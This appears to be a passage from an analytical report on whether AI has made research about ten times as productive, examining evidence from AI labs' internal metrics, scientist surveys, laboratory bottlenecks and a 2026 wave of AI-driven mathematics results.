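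This last step is demanding under the growth equation. Suppose the number of researchers doubles and experiment compute triples every year, and that this growth used to be just enough to keep algorithmic progress steady. To keep progress 2.5 times as fast, the combined research effort has to grow 2.5 times as fast too. Hiring and chip purchases continue as before, so AI has to supply the difference, and its uplift has to double about every three months. Starting from 6.3 (2.5 squared), the uplift would have to reach about 12 after three months, 25 after six and 90 after a year.

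We would therefore expect a tenfold uplift if AI had been the main cause of the faster pace for only two or three months. If AI had caused all of the speedup since October 2025, the uplift would now have to be far above anything Anthropic's staff report. Either AI became the main cause recently, which is close to METR's view, or improvements do not get harder to find as quickly as this calculation assumes.

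The staff's estimate of about twelvefold only weakly supports Cotra's figure. It comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

As with Greenblatt's rule, the result depends heavily on the weights. The required increase in labour is 3.7-fold with an exponent of 0.7 and 21-fold with 0.3. It is also larger if labour is a poor substitute for compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the figure from American manufacturing, it is about 12-fold instead of 6.3-fold, even without accounting for improvements getting harder to find.

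Cotra's figure could also be too high, because the calculation assumes that experiment compute has kept to its old trend. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. If Anthropic now had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend implied, labour would need to be only about 3.1 times as productive. Faster hiring would also mean that AI accounts for less of the speedup.

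Cotra's argument also assumes that when the AECI slope doubles, the growth rate of effective compute (training compute times the compute multipliers) doubles too. It may not, because a company that has learned to train its models especially well on automatically marked tasks could gain points faster without its algorithms improving equally fast in general.

The largest uncertainty is the size of the speed-up. The table applies the first two steps of Cotra's argument to other possible speed-ups, assuming that algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. It does not account for improvements becoming harder to find.

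| Speed-up in overall progress | Labour acceleration if AI caused all of it | Labour acceleration if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times | 1.8 to 2.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times | 2.2 to 2.7 times |
| 2 times | 6.3 to 9 times | 4.8 to 6.8 times |
| 3 times | 16 to 25 times | 12 to 18 times |

If the true speed-up is 1.4, there is no case for a tenfold gain in labour. Researchers would be getting two to three times as much done, about what Kwa inferred from the eightfold rise in code. Allowing for research getting harder over three months would raise the lower estimate only from 2.6 to about 3.3. The staff's twelvefold figure would then be about four times too high, and Anthropic would be well short of the doubling that its own criterion for dramatic acceleration requires. A modest error in the slope of an index produces a large error in the estimated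 gain in labour, because labour rises with the square of algorithmic progress.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI and kept less of the material secret. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Until June, the agents had worked less than people did. As at Anthropic, this measures how much AI is used, not how much more productive it makes researchers.

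At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. By November, some were using as much as $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Over 250 working days, that is about $150,000, $1.75 million and $5.75 million a year per researcher. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but dprkay calculates that even if they were only a tenth as high, spending could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable. Part of the recent growth in agent use therefore can't continue for long unless agents become cheaper.

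OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so agents may not be the main reason.

Compute still appears to be scarce. In August, OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra model, and the chips allocated to certain experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed chips went to other models, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. This supports Cotra's assumption that faster labour alone cannot speed up algorithm research proportionally.

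Agents have taken over some parts of research more than others. OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Between January and August, the use of agents grew in every phase, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments as they ran. Attendance fell at the regular sessions several teams held to help researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' work.

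People also still had to guide them. Over the previous six months, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

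OpenAI published a second study, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. It compared the company's spending on agents with its staff costs and examined how researchers divide their time. It also tracked code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the ECI, so it covered the inputs, daily work and results of research.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of trained models. By Amdahl's law, the work that isn't automated limits the overall speedup, so OpenAI could automate nearly all of its monitoring and still have to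 wait for people to write the inference code.

These success rates are much lower than benchmark results would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that agents at OpenAI complete 80 per cent of the time with the length implied by their ECI scores and METR's time-horizon tests. The implied length was 33 times longer, and 41 times longer with data from Google.

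Part of this gap is expected, because a researcher's request may depend on knowledge of the project that the agent lacks. People also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which keeps the success rate down. A constant gap would not affect METR's estimate, because METR compared the recent slope of an index with its earlier slope. If real tasks were always 33 times harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, progress on both could still have doubled in speed.

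A widening gap would be a bigger problem. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal task lengths grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. Four months is a short period, and changes in what researchers delegate could explain some of the difference. But if the gap keeps widening, the AECI overstates how fast models are improving at the work researchers give them, and the labour acceleration Cotra infers from it is also too high.

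## Gains and delays in the experimental sciences

AI researchers can test most of their ideas by running a program. Biologists, chemists and doctors usually also have to wait for physical processes, and AI has so far sped up their work less.

### Seven hours a week

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research.

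Someone who saves seven hours of a 40-hour week, or 17.5 per cent, does the same work in 33 hours and is about 1.2 times as fast. To be ten times as fast, they would have to do it in four hours.

The gain in research alone could be larger, because scientists also teach, referee papers and sit on committees. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examines 207,000 research sessions from August and September. According to a Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the study uses an estimate that research tasks fill only about 37 per cent of researchers' working time. That is about 15 hours of a 40-hour week, so seven more hours would raise research time by almost half, which is still a modest gain.

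Checking AI's work uses up some of the time saved. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 per cent of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI's output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already allow for this, someone who spends a quarter of them on checking is 1.15 times as fast. The scientists also came from online panels, which may contain too many frequent users of AI. METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

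In the survey, about 44 per cent of respondents said the main bottleneck in their research had moved over the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent and shrunk for about 25 per cent.

Having more ideas does not by itself lead to more discoveries. If a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and AI raises the number it thinks of from 25 to 50, it still tests only 20, and it gains only if those 20 are better than the ones it would have tested without AI. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which would make the extra ideas less valuable.

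Scientists also use AI least for some of the work that slows them down. Data collection takes about 29 per cent of research time but accounts for under 12 per cent of the sessions Anthropic studied. Writing takes 16 per cent of the time and accounts for 32 per cent of the sessions in Claude's ordinary interface. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found a similar pattern among 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Their scientific messages were mostly about reading and writing.

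### More papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for AI's effect in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. A detection program flagged abstracts with word patterns typical of a language model. The researchers treated an author's first flagged paper as the point when that author adopted AI, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had not adopted it.

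AI adopters' output rose by 36 per cent in a repository used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 per cent in one for biology and 60 per cent in one for the social sciences, law and humanities. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because someone who happens to write more papers in one year is also more likely to have one flagged as AI-assisted that year. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause.

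The gains were largest, at 43 to 89 per cent, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that AI helped a great deal with writing in English. That matters for scientists who had been at a disadvantage, but it doesn't speed up their experiments.

AI assistance also makes weak papers harder to spot. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to get through peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers can therefore learn less from how well a paper is written, and they have more papers to read.

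In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.85 times as many citations. This comparison between two groups does not show that AI tripled anyone's output, because productive scientists with large teams may take up new tools sooner.

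Hao and colleagues also found that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63 per cent and reduces their engagement with each other's work by 22 per cent. This is probably because AI works best where data are already plentiful, which draws scientists towards the same problems. We usually learn less from ten papers on one well-studied question than from ten papers on different questions.

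Career incentives could produce more papers even if AI added nothing to knowledge. Aiken et al. (2026) argue that science rewards speed and volume, which makes AI attractive whatever its effect on rigour. They cite a survey in which 58 per cent of researchers reported using AI in 2025, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Only 22 per cent of the American respondents thought it would improve the quality of their work.

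A November 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to offer more direct evidence, but its figures should carry no weight. It reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials when they had an AI tool. In May 2025, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and wanted the paper withdrawn, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

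### At the laboratory bench

A randomised trial gives better evidence about practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory, with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, although leading models were already outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

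The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so today's models might do better. Novices may also lack manual skills that advice can't teach, and an experienced biologist might benefit more from the same help.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has made one step of research almost instant, but later steps have gained much less so far. Working out a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent after AlphaFold, relative to proteins that already had one. Laboratories still determine structures at almost the same rate, because researchers use the predictions to help with that work instead of replacing it. Hill and Stein have found no sign so far that early drug development is turning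 to the newly predicted proteins.

### What sets the pace of an experiment

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that automation cannot hurry cell growth or chemical reactions. If human cells in a dish double once a day, growing a million from one cell takes 20 days. Animal studies of whether a drug causes cancer often last two years. A trial that measures five-year survival has to run for five years after the last patient joins. Doctors can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, but it may not predict who survives.

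Experiments also have to follow one another. Suppose a project needs five experiments of three months each, and the result of each determines what the next should be. Run in sequence, they take 15 months, however quickly an AI analyses the results. If each experiment has three possible results, the laboratory could cover every possibility by running 121 experiments at once, and would finish in three months. AI could reduce that number by predicting which results are likely, so that the laboratory runs only the experiments it will probably need. Even then, it would need far more equipment than before, and many scientists already struggle to get time on shared instruments.

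Other delays come from institutions. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, notes that revising a paper for peer review can take years and that finding willing reviewers now takes months. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, borrows a comparison to a motorway with a tollbooth, where adding lanes doesn't shorten the queue. People could choose to shorten these delays, unlike the time a cell takes to grow.

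### A drug that takes twelve years

Suppose a drug needs 12 years from first idea to approval, and three of those years are desk work, such as choosing a target, designing molecules and analysing data. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, it takes less than four months and the total falls to 9.3 years, which makes the project 1.29 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even instant desk work would make the project only 1.33 times as fast, because the other nine years would remain.

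Research productivity depends on how many projects succeed as well as how fast each one goes. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, though each would take as long as before. A tenfold gain this way would require every candidate to succeed. Smaller improvements are more plausible and could be combined with shorter trials, but they would show up in approvals only many years later.

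### The work that needs hands

Anthropic's study of how scientists use Claude includes an economic model, co-authored by Benjamin Jones, of how much such delays would limit each field. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) and 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) report the model's results for research output on a fixed budget.

| Field | Today's AI, used by everyone | AI does all the non-physical work |
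|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |
| The arts | 1.35 times | 15 to 16 times |

The ceiling of about 16 comes from assuming that a researcher costs $95 an hour, an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent can do an hour of human work in 12 minutes. That work would then cost $6 instead of $95, so a fixed budget would buy about 16 times as much. If AI cost half as much, the ceiling would double.

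In chemistry, biology and materials science, about 40 per cent of research time goes on physical work. If research needed physical and other work in fixed proportions, making the other work 16 times cheaper would raise output only 2.3-fold. The model gives a higher figure because, as in Jones's earlier model, a laboratory can spend some of its savings on more people to do physical work. With Jones's elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the gain would be about 3.3-fold.

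These are scenarios, and nobody has yet observed such gains. Even the first column assumes that every scientist adopts AI. Radar Digital notes that the model does not fully count the cost of equipment and materials. A chemist who runs three times as many reactions needs about three times as many chemicals, so the model probably overstates the gains for laboratory fields if the rest of it is right. It could understate them if robots take over the physical work.

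### Robots and simulations

An automated laboratory uses robots to prepare samples and run tests, and software uses the results to choose the next experiment. It can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as a person working 40. That helps most when the experiment is quick but handling the samples is slow.

So far, laboratory automation covers only a small part of science. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that the experiments researchers can automate are mostly limited to some in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind, which is investing in them, says they suit only some fields and are still early in development. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of these laboratories.

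The results of faster experiments also have to be correct. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of the compounds was new.

Simulation can replace a physical experiment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes scientists running sets of simulations and then building surrogate models, which are faster approximations of the simulations. These let them explore many more possibilities before starting laboratory work. Each run still costs money, so an AI agent has to choose which ones are worth doing.

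The accuracy of a simulation is limited by the measurements behind it. AlphaFold could learn from the many protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades. Such data are scarce for larger and more complex experiments. For example, a model meant to replace clinical trials might need data from those trials to predict how patients would respond to a new kind of drug.

### A century of biology in ten years

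Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast of a tenfold gain in science in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Taken literally, those figures imply a speedup of between fivefold and twentyfold. The period starts when "powerful AI" arrives, which Amodei described as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought could come as early as 2026.

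Amodei argued that a small number of discoveries, often new tools for measuring or changing cells, drive much of the progress in biology. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests that talent is scarce. Some discoveries also came long after they were possible. Biologists first saw CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei reasoned that with vastly more talent, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

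He also expected better drugs to need shorter trials. If a drug has twice the effect, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. COVID-19 vaccines went through trials unusually quickly, partly because their effect was so large.

Amodei cited physical delays as his reason for forecasting a tenfold gain rather than a hundredfold one, which would need too many experiments to work the first time. The disagreement is about whether those delays allow even a tenfold gain. In Jones's earlier model, if AI takes over 60 per cent of the tasks people now do, roughly the non-physical share in laboratory fields, productivity rises tenfold only if machines also become about a hundred times more productive. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on new tools that change what the physical work consists of, as gene editing did. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker raises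 a different doubt, that AI may speed up work with known methods and existing data and use up the easy discoveries, after which the gains would level off.

Two years later, some evidence supports Amodei's view of ideas. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, an AI agent, ranked their unpublished explanation first among five within two days. Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of his did. The company that built Co-Scientist chose these successes, and the liver drugs have worked only in cells so far. Still, the results suggest that AI can sometimes choose experiments better than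 an expert, which would help with the backlog.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude accelerates protein design* that Claude could match or outperform leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. R&D World reports that the company has also begun looking for its own drugs for diseases that the pharmaceutical industry neglects.

Drug development has not accelerated comparably. Hall finds that AI's recent advances in mathematics have not carried over to drug discovery or experimental biology. Anthropic itself says that many parts of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific ability.

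Scientists are still optimistic. OpenAI asked 250 of them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6 per cent expected it to come sooner with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the survey measures only expectations. Among the 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed, about 40 per cent thought AI would carry out whole research projects independently by 2030, and 16 per cent thought it never would.

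Amodei's forecast cannot yet be proved wrong. If powerful AI arrived today, the forecast period would end between 2031 and 2036. A drug that entered its first human trial now might still be waiting for approval in 2031.

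## What happened in mathematics in 2026 and who expected it

In 2026 AI changed mathematics far more than it changed the laboratory sciences. Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. They had listed many of their open problems long before AI could solve any of them, so we can compare the rate of solutions before and after that point, and check what people had expected.

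### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted solutions to the top 100 year by year. Thirty-two of these problems fell in the six months before the post appeared on 2 December, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The best earlier year had four.

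Thirty-two problems solved in six months is an annual rate of 64, sixteen times the old record. At most 31 were solved in those 34 years, or less than one a year, so the new rate is at least seventy times the average.

Neither multiple can last, because at most 68 of the 100 problems are still open. At 64 a year, they would run out within about 13 months, and they are probably harder than the ones already solved. Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, worries that people are using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most of them teach nobody anything. A count of solved problems can therefore show a burst of progress, but not whether research productivity has risen once or will keep rising.

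The ranking may also exaggerate the contrast with the past. A problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions than one that stayed open until 2026, so some older successes may be missing from the top 100. AI companies have a commercial reason to aim at famous problems, so the rest of mathematics may not have sped up as much.

A problem can be mentioned often without being important. Instead of counting mentions, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare pairs of problems and judge which matters more. The jump appears on that list too, because a single OpenAI release in October covered 90 of the 500 problems.

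Lists of problems leave out much of mathematics, such as developing theories, finding good definitions and explaining why things are true. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) judged in August that mathematics had probably accelerated but that this was hard to benchmark. In some areas, the number of papers mathematicians were posting had doubled in less than a year, but the value of the extra papers was unclear.

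### From ten results to the Riemann hypothesis

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved or made major advances on ten problems. There had been no progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade. Willison (2026) understood the cost to be under $2,000 a problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

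On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

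Unlike djbinder's count, these figures allow a rough estimate of productivity. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for an average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. Even the higher figure is well below a mathematician's yearly salary. The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the model, and OpenAI says its most striking result did not come from its standard procedure.

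That result concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Those zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they all sit on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of the strip. OpenAI's model ruled them out in a quarter of it. The standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number x is therefore wrong by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is 100 trillion, in a range that contains about 280 trillion primes. If Riemann was right, the error is at most about x^(1/2), or 100 million.

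On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. People played a larger part in this proof than in most of the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction, starting with an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

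The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. People solved one of them over the next 26 years. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

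A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately settled a 1979 conjecture in theoretical computer science, publishing their proofs within hours of each other. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that they proved VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The proofs show that there is no fast way to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers.

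### Why mathematics could move so fast

Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write every definition and step precisely enough for a computer to check. In ordinary text, the proof would have filled more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

Other people checked the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

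- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, so a bug in any one of them would not matter.

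Human review of AI-written code became a bottleneck at Anthropic, but in mathematics, people can trust a computer-checked proof after reading only the formal statement of the theorem. Automatic checking also helps train models, because developers can reward them for every proof that passes.

Mathematicians can also easily run many attempts in parallel. A biologist with 4,000 hypotheses needs 4,000 experiments, each with its own materials and waiting time. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems and discard the nine tenths of attempts that failed. With a public model, an attempt takes hardly any human effort. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes finding a lesser-known open problem, giving the model a link to it with a few words of encouragement, and waiting an hour or two.

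AI could also draw on a large stock of human methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that he found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No mathematician knows all of these methods well, so many useful combinations may have gone untried. If so, progress could slow once AI has tried most of them.

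Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single case, made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They made up 21 per cent of OpenAI's October results. These figures contradict the explanation that AI mainly searches for counterexamples.

### What AI has not solved

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows how a record can advance much faster than progress on the research question behind it. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Its rank is the number of independent points with fractional coordinates needed, together with a finite set of special points, to generate all other such points. Mathematicians look for curves of ever higher rank because they want to know whether ranks can grow without limit.

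Mathematicians took 18 years to raise the record rank of an elliptic curve from 28 to 29, which they did in 2024. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days in 2026. Their prompt was fairly simple, though both know the field well. In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li reached rank at least 32, according to theHigherGeometer (2026).

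Measured by records, this is an enormous acceleration. But Quanta Magazine's November article on the race presented it as an example of AI's current limits, because the searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper bound, and finding one more curve would not settle the question.

Understanding a result also takes longer than proving it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas from Alpöge's 17-million-line proof to take years. Until then, mathematicians can use the theorem but learn little from the argument. If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, the gain so far is much smaller than sixteenfold.

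AI is also still unlikely to succeed on any given problem. OpenAI's model made no publishable progress on more than 90 per cent of the problems it tried in October, and P versus NP remained open on 3 December.

### What mathematicians expected

Many mathematicians were astonished. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought OpenAI's October result on the zeta function was "complete science fiction". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. But these reactions came after the event, and people can misremember what they used to expect. Those who were not surprised also had less reason to write in.

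Views from before the wave are better evidence. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt called a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could then solve. In the interview's title, Epoch AI said that AI's mathematical abilities could be "jagged for a long time", meaning very strong on some problems and weak on others. That has held up fairly well, since the model that solved hundreds of open problems in October failed on thousands more. Output still rose hugely despite this unevenness.

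Jones also turned out to be right that AI could speed up pure mathematics far more than laboratory fields, though he gave no date.

By September 2026, Litt expected much more from AI. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) recalled that three years earlier AI could not reliably add two numbers, and that it was now resolving major open questions by itself. He found it hard to imagine this trend continuing for another year, but expected it to. Nine days later, in *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) wrote that nobody could predict where the field would be in even three months. The Riemann proof came within two months. Litt was right about the direction of progress, but knowing it did not let anyone predict which problem would be solved or when, as Auffinger had said.

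Prediction markets were slow to settle after the proof was public. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that the odds were split after Alpöge's announcement, and that some people were suspicious because it came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. The Lean check resolved most of those doubts the next day.

### Which signs came first

Several events pointed towards the October release, and each left room for doubt at the time.

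| Sign | Date | Time before the October release | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models solve five of six olympiad problems | July 2025 | 15 months | The problems had known answers |
| AI helps to solve about 50 Erdős problems | By late March 2026 | 6 months | Many were obscure |
| AI solves a first open problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath set | By late March 2026 | 6 months | It was only one problem |
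| Best model solves six or seven of ten research-level problems | June 2026 | 4 months | It still failed on the rest |
| Two old conjectures turn out to be false | Late July 2026 | 10 weeks | Both results were disproofs |
| OpenAI publishes ten results | 1 August 2026 | 9 weeks | The number of failures was unknown |

The olympiad results were the earliest warning but the least specific. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls them the tipping point and says few mathematicians had expected AI to get that good so quickly. The results showed that AI was improving faster than experts thought, but not that it could do research, so it was reasonable for a mathematician to remain sceptical in 2025.

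The Erdős problems were a better sign because nobody knew the answers in advance. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed more than a thousand problems, and a website tracks which remain open. Quanta Magazine reports that the site changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month, though some of those solutions were years old and had only just been found. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that AI had helped with around 50 by late March 2026. If that took six months, AI was helping with about eight a month, more than the earlier rate from all sources. Someone watching the site could have seen this acceleration half a year before October, although solving obscure problems did not mean that AI would go on to solve famous ones.

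The clearest warning came in June from First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers, and that four AI systems between them gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems. Because the test had a known number of problems and expert graders, the results were hard to dismiss as a few lucky successes. But they could also look unimpressive, since the best system alone received a low grade, which Howlett (2026) reported under the headline *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

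By August, there was enough information to estimate the size of October's results. Understanding AI noted that month that AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in FrontierMath, or 6 per cent, mostly among the less interesting ones. At that rate, AI would solve 240 of 4,000 problems, and in October OpenAI fully solved about 234. The close match is partly luck, since the problems were different and the model was newer. The success rate was public two months in advance, but outsiders did not know that OpenAI would try thousands of problems at once.

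Anyone following the early signs therefore had about four to six months of usable notice that AI would solve many open problems, but almost no notice of the Riemann proof. The first strong hint of that proof was the October result on the zeta function, only 45 days earlier.

Experts still disagree about whether a proof of P ≠ NP is near. In late November, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that one was not far off. Lance Fortnow, who wrote a book about the problem, said in December that he still saw no good approach and did not expect a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine.

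## How forecasters estimate the date of a tenfold gain

Hardly anyone directly forecasts the date of a tenfold gain in research productivity. Forecasters mostly predict milestones in AI research, such as when a company could do without its programmers. Forecasts for other fields often depend on these milestones. Amodei's forecast for biology, for example, depends on the arrival of "powerful AI". A forecaster therefore has to guess both how good AI must become before research goes ten times faster and how soon it will be that good.

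### Extending the time-horizon trend

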